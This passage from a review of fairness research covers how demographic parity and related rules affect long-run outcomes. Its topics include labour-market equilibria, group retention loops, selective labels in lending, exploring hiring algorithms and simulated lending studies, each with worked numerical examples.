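Moving to equality would raise B's average by about 4%, lower A's by 23%, and halve A's qualification rate. The total number of qualified people would fall, and someone who judged success only by the gap between the groups would miss this.

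An earlier paper, *Affirmative Action in a Competitive Economy* (Moro and Norman, 1999), examines what parity does in such an economy. Each firm must fill both kinds of job in proportion to the groups' shares of the population. Wages in the complex job rise with the test score, because a higher score means a better chance that the worker is qualified. Qualified people tend to score higher, so among people in the complex job, they earn more on average than unqualified people. Parity therefore typically strengthens B's incentive to invest, if everyone's investment is held constant. In Coate and Loury's model, the job pays everyone the same, so being qualified doesn't bring this extra reward.

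However, unequal equilibria can survive parity. Moro and Norman prove that for any production technology and any test of the kind they study, the groups remain unequal under some distribution of investment costs. They also show that if a few people would invest even without a financial reward, B's qualification rate under parity is always higher than in the most discriminatory equilibrium without it. This result doesn't cover economies that start from a milder inequality.

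Parity can also reduce B's pay. To meet the quota for complex jobs, firms must hire some members of B who are unlikely to be qualified, and these workers earn very little. Competition then lowers the pay of B's members in simple jobs to the same level. If simple jobs paid them more, a firm could hire the low-paid B workers away from complex jobs to replace its own B workers in simple jobs, without changing its output or breaking the quota. B's members in simple jobs therefore earn less than they produce, while A's members in simple jobs earn more than they produce.

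In an example by Moro and Norman, no member of B holds a complex job before the parity rule. The rule leaves B's qualification rate unchanged, lowers total output and makes B's members worse off on average, even though it raises their reward for investing. In another example, parity eliminates the unequal outcome and B gains. These results reverse the trade-off in the patronizing equilibrium, where B's members became less qualified but better off. Which model is closer to a real labour market depends largely on whether pay reflects individual productivity or comes with the job.

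### Employers who choose how closely to look

Coate and Loury also treat the test as fixed. In practice, an employer decides how much time to spend on each application, and that choice also affects the incentive to invest. If the employer spends very little time on applicants from B, a qualified person has little chance to stand out.

Fosgerau, Sethi and Weibull, in *Equilibrium Screening and Categorical Inequality*, study a screener who decides how carefully to examine each candidate. The model typically has several equilibria, and identical people from different groups can be treated differently. A quota for the disadvantaged group can lead the screener to examine candidates more carefully and candidates to invest more in becoming qualified, because it makes the equilibrium with the least screening and investment unstable. An employer that has to accept more people from group B has a reason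 to find out which members of that group are qualified. The patronizing result partly reflects the assumption that employers respond to a quota only by lowering the standard.

Employers may not want to end the inequality. Echenique and Li show in *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* that when attention is costly, an employer may gather information in a way that favours one of two identical groups and discourages the other from investing. The employer prefers this unequal equilibrium to all others if attention is moderately costly and investment costs little and is likely to succeed. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, employers would gain if B invested more.

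When places are limited, a person's incentive to invest also depends substantially on the strength of their competitors, according to Cotton, Hickman and Price in *Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation*. Exact parity with a fixed number of places splits one contest into two, with each group competing only for its own share. A member of B who had no realistic chance against A's best candidates may now find it worthwhile to invest, while one already near the top may be able to invest less. The average effect on B therefore depends on how many of its members are in each position.

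### Parity only at entry

A patronizing employer can also change how later employers see B. In the three-result example without parity, everyone hired from B is qualified, as are 95% of those hired from A. In the patronizing equilibrium, 95% of those hired from A are still qualified, but only 24% of those hired from B are. A second employer who knew only an applicant's group and that they had held the job would have good reason to treat the two groups differently.

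Hu and Chen (2018), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, avoid this problem by letting later employers see each person's work record. In their two-stage labour market, employers must follow demographic parity when they hire for temporary jobs but can hire whomever they like for permanent ones. People who don't get a temporary job can never compete for a permanent skilled job, so unequal hiring for temporary jobs would permanently exclude capable people.

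The process runs as follows:

1. People choose how much to invest in education. Investing is cheaper for those with more ability, and for members of a group with a better reputation. A group's reputation is the share of all its members who have recently done good work.
2. Employers see how much each person has invested and hire the same share of each group for temporary jobs, taking the highest investors first.
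3. More investment makes a worker more likely to be qualified. Qualified workers find effort less costly, and effort makes good work more likely.
4. Permanent employers hire workers whose records are consistent with steady effort.
5. Good work improves the group's reputation, which lowers the cost of investing for its next generation.

Hu and Chen assume that ability has the same distribution in both groups, so hiring the same share of each selects equally able people. The workers hired from B are still less likely to be qualified, because B's poorer reputation made education more expensive for them.

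In Hu and Chen's model, employers can see investment directly, so this does not produce a patronizing equilibrium. Employers may require less investment from B, but they still reject anyone who invests nothing. In Coate and Loury's model, employers see only a noisy test, so people who have not invested at all can pass if the threshold is low enough. Hu and Chen's more favourable result depends partly on this difference.

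### Why the gap closes, and when it might not

Hu and Chen prove that parity at entry leads both groups to the same reputation. The argument concerns how much of a gap in qualifications passes through to the quality of work:

gap in good work = ε × gap in qualifications

ε = F_U·(p_H − p_U) − F_Q·(p_H − p_Q)

Here p_H is the chance that a worker who makes an effort does good work. Without effort, the chance is p_Q for a qualified worker and p_U for an unqualified one. F_Q and F_U are the shares of qualified and unqualified workers who make no effort. Suppose p_H is 0.9, p_Q is 0.5, p_U is 0.3, and 30% of qualified and 60% of unqualified workers make no effort. Then ε is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24, so a 20-point gap in qualifications produces only a 4.8-point gap in good work.

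The gap in good work then affects the next generation's qualifications through reputation. If each point of the gap in good work adds one point to the next generation's qualification gap, the qualification gap shrinks from 20 points to 4.8 and then to about 1.2. If each point adds five, the qualification gap grows from 20 points to 24. In this example, the groups converge only if each point adds less than about 4.2.

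The proof requires that a gap in good work never produces a larger gap in qualifications. Hu and Chen infer this from the proportional representation that parity gives both groups. But proportional representation does not limit how strongly reputation affects the cost of education, and neither do the model's other stated assumptions. The theorem must therefore also assume that reputation has only a moderate effect on this cost. If a poor reputation makes education much more expensive, parity at entry may not be enough to close the gap between the groups.

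Parity still matters to the argument because a group's reputation is measured across all its members, not only those with jobs. Suppose workers from both groups do good work 70% of the time, but employers hire 30% of group A and 15% of group B. The groups' reputations are then 21% and 10.5%. Under parity, equal performance produces equal reputations. Hu and Chen show that if employers instead apply the same investment threshold to everyone, the difference in reputation can persist indefinitely.

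The result also depends on the two groups having equal ability. If an earlier disadvantage, such as poor childhood health, had reduced ability in B, hiring equal shares of each group would no longer select equally able workers. B's workers could then do good work less often even if the same share of them were qualified, and the groups' reputations would not fully converge.

Hu and Chen conclude that the parity rule can be temporary, because employers would choose equal acceptance rates anyway once the groups have equal reputations. But the proof of convergence assumes that the rule stays in force throughout, so it does not show when the rule can safely end. Hu and Chen's analysis of hiring with a single threshold also does not guarantee that a gap shrinks without parity. If the government ended the rule slightly too soon, or chance later gave one group a small lead, the gap might reopen,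 as in Pokharel and colleagues' college model.

*Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017), an earlier version of the work, stated that the equal outcome makes some people better off and nobody worse off than hiring without the rule. The 2018 paper limits this claim to markets where employers want more skilled workers than they can find and wages are already at their maximum. Otherwise, the additional good workers from B would lower everyone's wages.

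The claim also requires that members of A who lose their places at entry would not have won permanent jobs anyway. Hu and Chen assume this by requiring higher ability for permanent jobs than for entry. Even then, those members of A lose temporary jobs, and the comparison doesn't count this loss. Hu and Chen also caution that outcomes on the way to equality may not satisfy any notion of individual or group fairness.

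### Learning the job or learning the test

In all these models, investing makes people better workers, or at least more likely to be good ones. Hu and Chen contrast their model with Michael Spence's theory of education as a signal, in which education helps people get hired without making them more productive. Similarly, coaching that teaches only how to pass a test raises scores without improving anything else.

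Like investing, coaching is worthwhile if it costs less than the value of the job times the increase in the chance of acceptance. Suppose that, in the three-result example without parity, people can pay 30 for coaching that turns a fail into an unclear result. Employers accept unclear results from A, so an unqualified member of A who buys coaching is certain to get the job. Members of A then become qualified only if doing so costs them less than 30, and A's qualification rate falls from 80% to 30%.

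Employers then find that most people with unclear results are unqualified and stop accepting them. Coaching no longer helps, and half of A invest because only a pass now leads to a job. A and B both end up with a 50% qualification rate and a 25% acceptance rate. Demographic parity holds without anyone imposing it, but only because A is worse off than before, and B is no better off.

A very low standard weakens the incentive to game the test as well as the incentive to learn. In the patronizing equilibrium, employers already accept three-quarters of the B members who fail the test, so coaching would be worth only 20 to an unqualified member of B, and nobody in B would buy it at a price of 30. A fall in coaching after parity is introduced would therefore not show that more people were learning the job.

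## Theory: who stays in the pool, and whose outcomes are recorded

Most of the models so far assume that people keep applying however the decision-maker treats them, and that the decision-maker learns everything it needs to know about them. In practice, people may leave after a bad experience, and a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Demographic parity affects both who stays in the pool and what the decision-maker can learn from its records.

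### How departures change the size of a group

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, describe each group's size with one equation:

next size = current size × retention rate + arrivals

Suppose 100 new people join each group every round, and 90% of A's members and 80% of B's stay for the next. A grows until it has 1,000 members, when the 100 who leave balance the 100 who arrive. B stops growing at 500. In general, the long-run size is arrivals / (1 − retention rate). Small differences in retention therefore matter most when few people leave. Retention rates of 50% and 40%, also ten points apart, would produce groups of 200 and 167.

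### Why parity may not stop the loop

Retention can also depend on group size. Zhang and colleagues assume that the decision-maker picks the rule with the fewest total errors across everyone now in the pool. A larger group contributes more to that total, so as it grows, the rule moves towards the one that makes the fewest errors on that group. The smaller group then suffers more errors, more of its members leave, and it has even less influence on the rule in the next round.

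Parity does not prevent this, because the decision-maker still chooses the common acceptance rate. Suppose an institution would make the fewest errors about A by accepting 60% of it, and the fewest about B by accepting 30%. If a is the common acceptance rate, let the error rates be

error rate in A = 0.1 + 2·(a − 0.6)²

error rate in B = 0.1 + 2·(a − 0.3)²

Everyone who suffers an error leaves. In each round, 200 people join group A and 100 join group B. The value of a that produces the fewest errors overall is the average of 60% and 30%, weighted by each group's share of the pool.

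| | Acceptance rate in both groups | Retention, A | Retention, B | Members of A | Members of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 50.0% | 88.0% | 82.0% | 200 | 100 |
| Round 5 | 50.8% | 88.3% | 81.3% | 790 | 347 |
| Round 10 | 51.8% | 88.6% | 80.5% | 1,223 | 462 |
| Long run | 54.0% | 89.3% | 78.5% | 1,867 | 464 |

Parity holds in every round, but B ends up with a fifth of the pool despite supplying a third of the arrivals.

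Zhang and colleagues trace the loop to a monotonicity condition, under which any rise in a group's share of the pool leads the decision-maker to adopt a rule that raises that group's retention rate and lowers the other's. If the condition holds and the groups start small and in proportion to their arrivals, a group whose share begins to fall keeps losing share every round. The condition holds under parity, equal opportunity or a single threshold when people leave because of errors and each group's score distribution stays fixed. It also holds if people leave because too many of their own group's awards go to unqualified members. If the scores shift slowly in response to decisions, the imbalance can grow even faster.

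Zhang and colleagues warn that a group may eventually disappear from the pool. In their basic model, steady arrivals keep the group's numbers up, so only its share of the pool can approach zero. This happens only if members of the other group hardly ever leave. For the group itself to disappear, fewer of its members would also have to join the pool.

**Equalising the loss.** If errors drive people away, the decision-maker can break the feedback loop by giving both groups the same error rate, which Zhang and colleagues call equalised loss. Both groups then retain the same share of their members, and their sizes settle in proportion to their arrivals. In the example, the institution could accept 60% of A and 30% of B. Both error rates would be 10%, and the groups would reach 2,000 and 1,000, but the 30-point gap in acceptance rates would violate demographic parity.

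Equalised loss can also do harm. Suppose B's error rate could never go below 15%. The institution would then have to raise A's error rate to 15%, and A would shrink from 2,000 members to 1,333. This would keep the ratio of A to B at two to one, but B would have 667 members, the same number as if the institution served each group as accurately as it could.

### When parity keeps the groups in balance

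Parity works better when people leave because of rejection. Let s₁ be the chance that an accepted person stays and s₀ the chance that a rejected person stays. A group with acceptance rate a then has

retention rate = a·s₁ + (1 − a)·s₀

If s₁ and s₀ are the same in both groups, equal acceptance rates produce equal retention rates. The next table shows how many members A has in the long run for each member of B, using s₁ = 95%, s₀ = 70%, and the acceptance rates and arrivals from the example above.

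| Why people leave | Demographic parity | Equalised loss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Rejection | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Each rule keeps the groups at the two-to-one ratio in which they arrive in one case but not in the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fairness rule should equalise whatever makes people leave. They suggest that errors matter most in speech recognition and medical diagnosis, and rejections in loan and job applications. By that reasoning, parity suits lending and hiring better than their main theorem might imply.

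The groups must also respond to rejection in the same way. If only 60% of B's rejected members stay, compared with 70% of A's, A ends up with about 2.6 members for each member of B under parity. If errors discourage newcomers while rejections drive away existing applicants, neither rule alone is enough. The groups then keep their proportions only if the share of potential newcomers who join, divided by the share of members who leave, is the same in both.

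Losses can build up faster when newcomers resemble existing users. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, simulate a platform with 505 users from A and 495 from B. In each round, a member of A has a 50% chance of receiving a recommendation and a member of B has a 40% chance. Users who don't receive one leave, and the platform fills each vacancy from A or B with probabilities equal to their current shares. In the simulation, B shrinks to a small fraction of the users. Under these rules, B's share would average about 26% after ten rounds and 11% after twenty.

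Giving both groups the same chance would remove the steady pressure on B, but it would not restore a balance that had already shifted, because newcomers would keep matching the existing mix. Random gains and losses would also accumulate, as they did in Pokharel and colleagues' college model.

### Simulations of departure

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data, assuming that errors drive people away. Group B's scores were a weaker guide to who was qualified, although 60% of its members were qualified compared with 40% of A's. Under parity, equal opportunity and a single threshold, A came to dominate the pool, in some runs even when B had three times as many arrivals. Equalised loss kept both groups in proportion to their arrivals. A group can therefore shrink as a share of the pool because its members are harder to judge, even if more of them are qualified.

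The result depended on why people left. When departures depended on the type of error that the paper's version of equal opportunity equalises, that rule preserved the balance better than the others. When qualified and unqualified people each responded to errors made about people like them, none of the four rules preserved it.

Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on American census records to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year, with groups defined by sex, race or nationality. The records do not follow people over time, so the researchers again assumed that equal numbers join each group and that errors cause people to leave. They compared a single threshold, equal opportunity and equalised loss. These runs can illustrate how a retention loop might work with real features, but they provide no direct evidence about demographic parity because they did not include it.

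### Protecting groups that nobody has identified

The idea of a retention loop comes from *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018). It concerns products such as speech recognisers, which make more mistakes with minority accents. Speakers with those accents may stop using the product, leaving the developer with even less data on them. The developer often doesn't know each user's group, so it cannot equalise anything between groups.

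Hashimoto and colleagues show that the loop can start even when groups begin equal. In one simulation, the same classifier was equally accurate for two groups of the same size. Chance then left one group with slightly fewer users, and retraining favoured the larger one. After 500 rounds, almost nobody from the smaller group remained.

Their remedy is to train the system for the worst case. The developer minimises the highest average loss that could result from reweighting the data within a set limit, rather than the ordinary average loss. The method ignores users whose loss is below a cut-off and gives extra weight to the largest losses. If every group makes up at least a chosen share of the users, the method caps each group's loss, whoever its members are. Unlike equalised loss, it never requires the developer to serve one group worse to match another. In the simulation, accuracy for the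 smaller group stayed at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on text autocompletion, using 1,000 responses from online workers. Each worker retyped ten tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. For African-American English, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, while the figures for Standard American English fell slightly. If new users arrived at a constant rate, that increase in retention would double the group's long-run size. But the researchers simulated the later rounds from the survey answers, and the workers did not necessarily speak the dialects they were assigned.

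Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered historical discrimination.

### Outcomes that the decision-maker never sees

People who stay in the pool can still be missing from the outcome records. A university sees students' grades only if it admits them, as *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) points out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how past bail decisions prevent courts from observing the outcomes they want to predict. Researchers call such data selective labels.

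An auditor can check parity even when labels are selective, because parity depends only on decisions. Finding out what parity has achieved is harder. According to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), an auditor cannot use selectively labeled data to determine a fairness measure that depends on outcomes without making further assumptions.

Suppose a bank accepts 40 of 100 applicants from each group.

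| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 | 40 |
| Accepted and repaid | 36 | 36 |
| Rejected | 60 | 60 |
| Rejected, but would have repaid | 30 | 6 |
| Qualification rate among accepted people | 90% | 90% |
| Qualification rate in the whole group | 66% | 42% |

The groups look equally qualified in the bank's records, but they are actually 24 points apart. If prospects worsened further among the people in B whom the bank rejects, the records would not change.

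The bank also cannot detect a violation of equal opportunity from its records. It accepts 55% of A's qualified applicants and 86% of B's. But it learns who is qualified only among the applicants it accepts, so in its own data the acceptance rate for qualified applicants is 100% in both groups. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove that equality among accepted people does not guarantee equality in the population, whether the measure is qualification, accuracy or equal opportunity.

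A bank could try to fill the gaps by predicting what rejected applicants would have done. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo show how mistakes in these predictions distort the gap in qualification rates:

estimated gap = true gap + r_A·ε_A − r_B·ε_B

Here r is a group's rejection rate, and ε is the average amount by which the bank overestimates the qualification rate of the people it rejected. Suppose the bank predicts that 30% of the rejected applicants in each group would have repaid, but the true figures are 50% for A and 10% for B. Then ε_A is −20 points and ε_B is +20 points. The estimated gap is 24 − 0.6 × 20 − 0.6 × 20 = 0, so the bank still believes the groups are equal.

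Under parity, both groups have the same rejection rate r, so the distortion simplifies to r·(ε_A − ε_B). Equal mistakes about the two groups cancel out, and any remaining distortion shrinks as the bank accepts more people.

### How parity can correct a wrong belief

Accepting more people from B can also provide the missing data. Suppose a bank breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. It believes that 60% of a certain type of applicant from B would repay, when in fact 85% would. With no fairness rule, it refuses all of them and never discovers its mistake.

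Now suppose the parity rule leads the bank to lend to these applicants. How fast the bank learns depends on how firmly it holds its belief about them. If that belief carries as much weight as ten earlier loans, six of them repaid, then 40 new loans with 34 repayments bring its estimate to 40 out of 50, or 80%. The bank would then be willing to keep lending to them without the rule.

This benefit requires over-acceptance, because a bank that reaches parity by refusing more of A's applicants makes no extra loans to B and so learns nothing new about that group. It also requires the belief about B to be wrong. In Coate and Loury's model, employers' low opinion of B is accurate, so more data would only confirm it.

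The recorded outcome must also be a good measure. *Don't Throw it Away!* notes that institutions often cannot observe what they care about and record a substitute instead. If a university's grades were biased against B, admitting more students from B would increase the number of biased grades.

### Retraining on past decisions

Organisations often retrain a model on the outcomes of decisions that an earlier version made. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can preserve an early mistake. The paper uses the 2003 American credit scores to simulate a new bank, for a population that was 80% white and 20% black. The bank knew each applicant's score but not how scores related to repayment. It first lent only to applicants above a chosen score, trained a model on the results, and then lent to everyone whose predicted chance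 of repaying exceeded 70%.

When the initial threshold was 650 or higher, the resulting policy satisfied demographic parity but was almost useless to the bank, no matter how much data the bank had collected. A rule that accepts everyone or nobody always satisfies parity, so equal acceptance rates are no evidence that a bank has learned to judge either group. Lower initial thresholds could bring the bank close to its maximum profit, with a smaller gap in acceptance rates than under the most profitable policy.

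More rounds of retraining may not help, because many learning methods change a rule only when it makes errors on the available data. If a bank starts out so strict that everyone it accepts repays, it sees no errors and has no reason to loosen its rule. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that such a bank never reaches the best policy if every retraining leaves its earlier rejections in place. They apply this result to learning without a fairness constraint. A parity rule could get the bank to loosen its rule by making it accept people it would otherwise keep refusing.

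Kilbertus and colleagues propose the more direct solution of giving every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. If the bank accepts one in ten low scorers at random, it can count each of their outcomes ten times to estimate how all low scorers would behave. It can then choose a policy that maximises profit minus a penalty for unequal acceptance rates. In theory, this lets the bank get as close as it likes to the best policy.

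Under parity, a bank still accepts the highest scorers in each group, so it learns about people just below its old threshold but nothing about those much further down. Accepting some applicants at random supplies that missing information, but estimates based on a few heavily weighted outcomes can be very unreliable. Some uses of chance would also be hard to defend. Kilbertus and colleagues describe releasing defendants by coin flip as unethical or unacceptably costly.

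### An algorithm that accounts for missing outcomes

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo combine exploration with their formula for the estimated gap. If the estimated gap and the distortion are each at most half of a chosen limit, the true gap is within that limit. The bank cannot observe the distortion but can estimate it by giving extra weight to accepted people who resemble those it rejected. This requires every kind of rejected person to have had some earlier chance of acceptance.

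The SELLF algorithm learns by trial and error in a simulated population. It loses reward when the estimated gap exceeds half the limit, and it is also penalized when the people it rejects differ too much from those it has accepted. This penalty encourages it to accept some risky applicants, which makes its estimates more reliable.

The researchers tested SELLF in three simulations that started from real data, with a limit of 5 percentage points. "Full information" in the table is an existing fairness algorithm that had access to everyone's outcomes.

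| Average gap in | No fairness rule | Full information | SELLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, equal opportunity | 38 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Bail, accuracy | 9 points | 8 points | 5 points |
| Exam preparation, qualification rates | 15 points | 12 points | 12 points |

In the lending simulation, three other constrained algorithms left gaps of 30 to 41 points because they measured equal opportunity only among accepted people, where the gap is always zero. SELLF earned less than these algorithms but more than the one with full information. No algorithm met the limit in the exam simulation, where qualification rates depended heavily on the students' starting points. The tests did not include a parity rule, but they show that a rule can fail badly if its users measure success only among the people they accepted.

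### Hiring algorithms that explore

An employer can also explore without a fairness rule. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in areas like consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about a tenth of those interviewed were hired.

Li and colleagues compared the recruiters' choices with those of two algorithms. A conventional algorithm selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. An exploring algorithm ranked applicants by an optimistic estimate of that chance, so when two applicants had the same predicted chance, it ranked the one with the less certain prediction higher. Both algorithms updated their predictions as new results came in, but only the exploring algorithm factored the value of learning into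 its selections.

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of the applicants. The two interview rates in the table are calculated assuming that each method selects the same number of people.

| Method | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Interview rate, Black and Hispanic applicants | Interview rate, other applicants | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 3.8% | 5.5% | 10% |
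| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 1.7% | 5.8% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 9.9% | 4.6% | 27% |

None of the methods satisfies demographic parity, which would give Black and Hispanic applicants 13% of the interviews. The exploring algorithm gives them more than that because it gives extra weight to applicants the company knows little about. That weight should shrink as the company collects more data, whereas a parity rule would keep the shares fixed.

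The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, since the company never interviewed many of the people they selected. Li and colleagues checked these estimates in three ways. They looked only at interviewed applicants, they used those applicants to estimate results for similar people who had not been interviewed, and they used the company's random assignment of applicants to stricter or more lenient recruiters. The algorithms did better than the recruiters in all three checks. But the exploring algorithm could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also chosen to interview, so the study did not test it in full operation. The study also measured quality by the company's own hiring decisions, and performance ratings were available for only a few employees.

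Li and colleagues also found that the exploring algorithm selected better candidates than a conventional algorithm with a quota for each group. Such a quota changes how many people from B the employer interviews, but the algorithm still picks those who most resemble past successes. In an extension that simulated changes in applicants' quality over time, exploring algorithms learned about these changes more effectively. An employer that relied on old records could miss an improvement in B's qualifications, even if parity had helped cause it.

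## Simulations with trained models and realistic data

Lending records usually contain the results of a single lending policy, so researchers cannot use them to find out what demographic parity would do over many rounds. Testing other policies on real borrowers would mean using some that researchers expect to do harm. *Simulating Eutopia* gives these as reasons to use simulation. In a simulation, a program accepts or rejects artificial applicants, whose circumstances then change according to rules the researchers wrote.

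The credit-score simulations in earlier sections illustrated mathematical models. The studies in this section rely mainly on simulation, often with trained models making the decisions. Few of them impose demographic parity, and only one imposes it round after round.

### Google's lending simulator

In 2020, Google released ML-fairness-gym, a set of simulated environments for studying repeated decisions. D'Amour and colleagues used it in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020) to extend Liu and colleagues' one-round lending model to many rounds. Srinivasan describes the results in *ML-fairness-gym* (2020). Repayment still raises a borrower's score and default still lowers it, but the same people can now apply again.

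The experiment ran for 100 steps and compared a lender that maximised profit with one that also had to satisfy equal opportunity. It did not test demographic parity. The equal-opportunity lender sometimes set a lower threshold for group B and gave it many more loans, but the gap in credit scores between the groups grew wider than under the profit-maximising lender. Srinivasan notes that whether B was worse off depends on whether one counts credit scores or loans. The equal-opportunity lender gave qualified applicants from both groups the same chance of a loan at each step, but not over the whole run. Demographic parity can also hold at each step and fail over the whole run if the number of applicants changes between steps.

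These results do not show how parity would have performed. In the three-score example, parity led to more lending than equal opportunity for some group sizes and less for others.

The paper's other two experiments concern attention allocation and college admissions. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes both environments. In the first, an agent chooses which sites to monitor for incidents, so there are no applicants to accept or reject. In the second, a college admits students who can improve their applications at a cost, for example by taking a preparation course. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) uses a version of the college experiment and takes three measures from D'Amour and colleagues: each group's average cost of getting in, the number admitted from each group, and the share of capable applicants admitted. These measures can reveal unequal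 admissions, but using them doesn't require the college to equalise its acceptance rates.

### Standard classifiers under a parity rule

The bank in Liu and colleagues' theory knew each applicant's chance of repaying and set ideal thresholds. In *Supposedly Fair Classification Systems and Their Impacts* (2022), Jorgensen, Black and colleagues replaced this bank with ordinary machine-learning classifiers. They generated 100,000 borrowers from American credit scores from 2003, about 12% of them black and 88% white. They then trained four kinds of classifier to use each person's score and race to predict whether they would repay.

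The researchers applied five fairness rules to each classifier, using two methods from the Fairlearn library that balance accuracy against a chosen rule. As in Liu and colleagues' simulation, a repayment added 75 points, a default removed 150, and there was only one round. The table gives the range of results for three of the rules, with eight runs for each.

| Rule | Change in black group's mean score | Change in white group's mean score |
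|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to +7.5 | +37.0 to +39.3 |
| Demographic parity | −38.6 to −23.2 | +38.2 to +39.7 |
| Equal opportunity | −16.9 to +7.5 | +38.2 to +39.7 |
| Equal error rates | +6.3 to +8.3 | +34.6 to +39.3 |

Parity lowered the black group's average score in every run. The kind of classifier mattered less than the fairness rule and the method of enforcing it.

The likely reason is that these classifiers approve loans at a low threshold. Training for accuracy counts a bad loan and a wrongly refused loan as equal errors, so the classifier tends to accept anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. A loan raises the expected score only if that chance is above 67%, and Liu and colleagues' bank required at least 80%. White borrowers also outnumber black borrowers by more than seven to one, so the most accurate way to equalise acceptance rates is to raise the black group's rate to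 roughly the white group's level.

One of the decision-tree runs involved heavy over-lending. Under parity, the classifier accepted 77.5% of all borrowers, and the black group's average score fell by 38.4 points. If the acceptance rate was the same in both groups, about 35% of the black group received a loan and repaid it, while 43% received one and defaulted. The average would have fallen even if a repayment had added as many points as a default removed.

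Jorgensen and colleagues contrast the losses under equal opportunity with Liu and colleagues' finding that this rule avoids over-lending in certain conditions. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues' assumptions exclude a lender with a 50% cut-off. In practice, adding a standard fairness method to a classifier trained for accuracy can do more harm than imposing the same rule on a cautious bank.

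### Parity in every round

Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, imposed parity repeatedly, over five rounds of simulated lending. They trained the lender on 4,000 artificial applicants and tested it on another 1,000. Each applicant could see the decisions made about ten neighbours, eight of them from the same group. A rejected applicant stopped applying in any of three cases:

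- They would have defaulted.
- They would have repaid, and this was their second rejection in a row.
- Among their neighbours, the lender had rejected their own group more often than the other group.

The table shows the results in the fifth round. Long-term unfairness measures how far the groups' outcomes diverge as the effects of successive decisions build up, where zero means no difference.

| Rule | Accuracy | Long-term unfairness | Applicants remaining | Gap in retention between groups |
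|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 0.244 | 15.0% | 14.0 points |
| Demographic parity | 68.5% | 0.610 | 18.0% | 2.8 points |
| Equal opportunity | 69.0% | 0.329 | 22.4% | 3.6 points |

Without a rule, B's members left much faster than A's, and the retention gap was already 26.6 points in the second round. Parity cut that gap to 9.4 points but reversed it, so A's members left faster. The 2.8-point gap in the last round is weak evidence that the reversal lasted, because with about 500 people in each group at the start, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

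Long-term unfairness was more than twice as high under parity as with no rule. Part of the divergence between the groups is built into the simulation, which raises every applicant's characteristics by a fixed amount each round, 1.0 for A but only 0.2 for B, whatever the lender decides. This drift applies under every policy, so it cannot by itself explain why parity did worst. Over-lending may be part of the explanation, because a default worsens a borrower's characteristics and a rejection does not.

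The lender with no rule also looked as fair as it did partly because disadvantaged applicants had left the pool. When Dankloff and colleagues kept everyone in the pool, that lender's unfairness score was worse. Under parity, departures instead made the score worse from the fourth round onwards. The researchers describe these results as preliminary and have yet to test how the number of neighbours or the mix of groups affects them.

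### Equal approval rates but unequal borrowing

Acceptance rates cover only the people who apply, so two groups can have equal rates while one receives far more loans. This happened in *Simulating Eutopia*, although none of its lenders had to satisfy demographic parity. The simulation has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, and its starting population comes from American census data. People apply more often when their group is wealthier or has recently received more approvals. After training, each lender operated for 3,000 episodes of 200 decision steps, and the results are averages over ten runs.

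The lender trained to satisfy equal opportunity nearly satisfied demographic parity too, with approval rates that differed by only 0.01. But men started wealthier, made four times as many applications and received four times as many loans per person. The final gap in average wealth was about 1,087 units, not much below the 1,181 left by a similar lender with no fairness rule.

A second type of lender did not account for how its decisions would affect future applications. In five of the six versions with a fairness objective, this lender ended up approving almost everyone, so approval rates were nearly equal, but the wealth gap was still more than 3,100 units.

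These results depend on how the simulation treats borrowing. A repaid loan increases the borrower's wealth and a default leaves it unchanged, so a group that applies more often tends to gain more. Under these assumptions, equal approval rates cannot close a wealth gap that comes from unequal numbers of applications.

### Equal shares of help for job-seekers

*Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2023) simulates a public employment service inspired by Austria's. Each job-seeker has two skills, and members of group A are better on average at the second. Employers see both skills, but the employment service sees only the first. It predicts who will find work soon and gives those people one round of help. Everyone else leaves the job market for five steps and receives six rounds of help.

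The researchers tried four ways of distributing the help, in a labour market that was either neutral or biased against B, and averaged ten runs for each combination. They compared a prediction method that ignored group membership with one that used it, but did not impose a parity rule.

The first skill has the same distribution in both groups, so the method that ignored group membership would assign roughly equal shares of each group's newcomers to the longer programme, which is close to demographic parity. With this method, the skill gap between the groups barely changed in the neutral market. The other method assigned more of B to the longer programme, and the gap narrowed under all four ways of distributing help but never closed.

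Using group membership also led the service to misclassify some people solely because of their group. In the neutral market, 10–20% of the people it classified as having poor prospects actually had good ones and would have been classified correctly if they had belonged to the other group. The share was about twice as high in the biased market.

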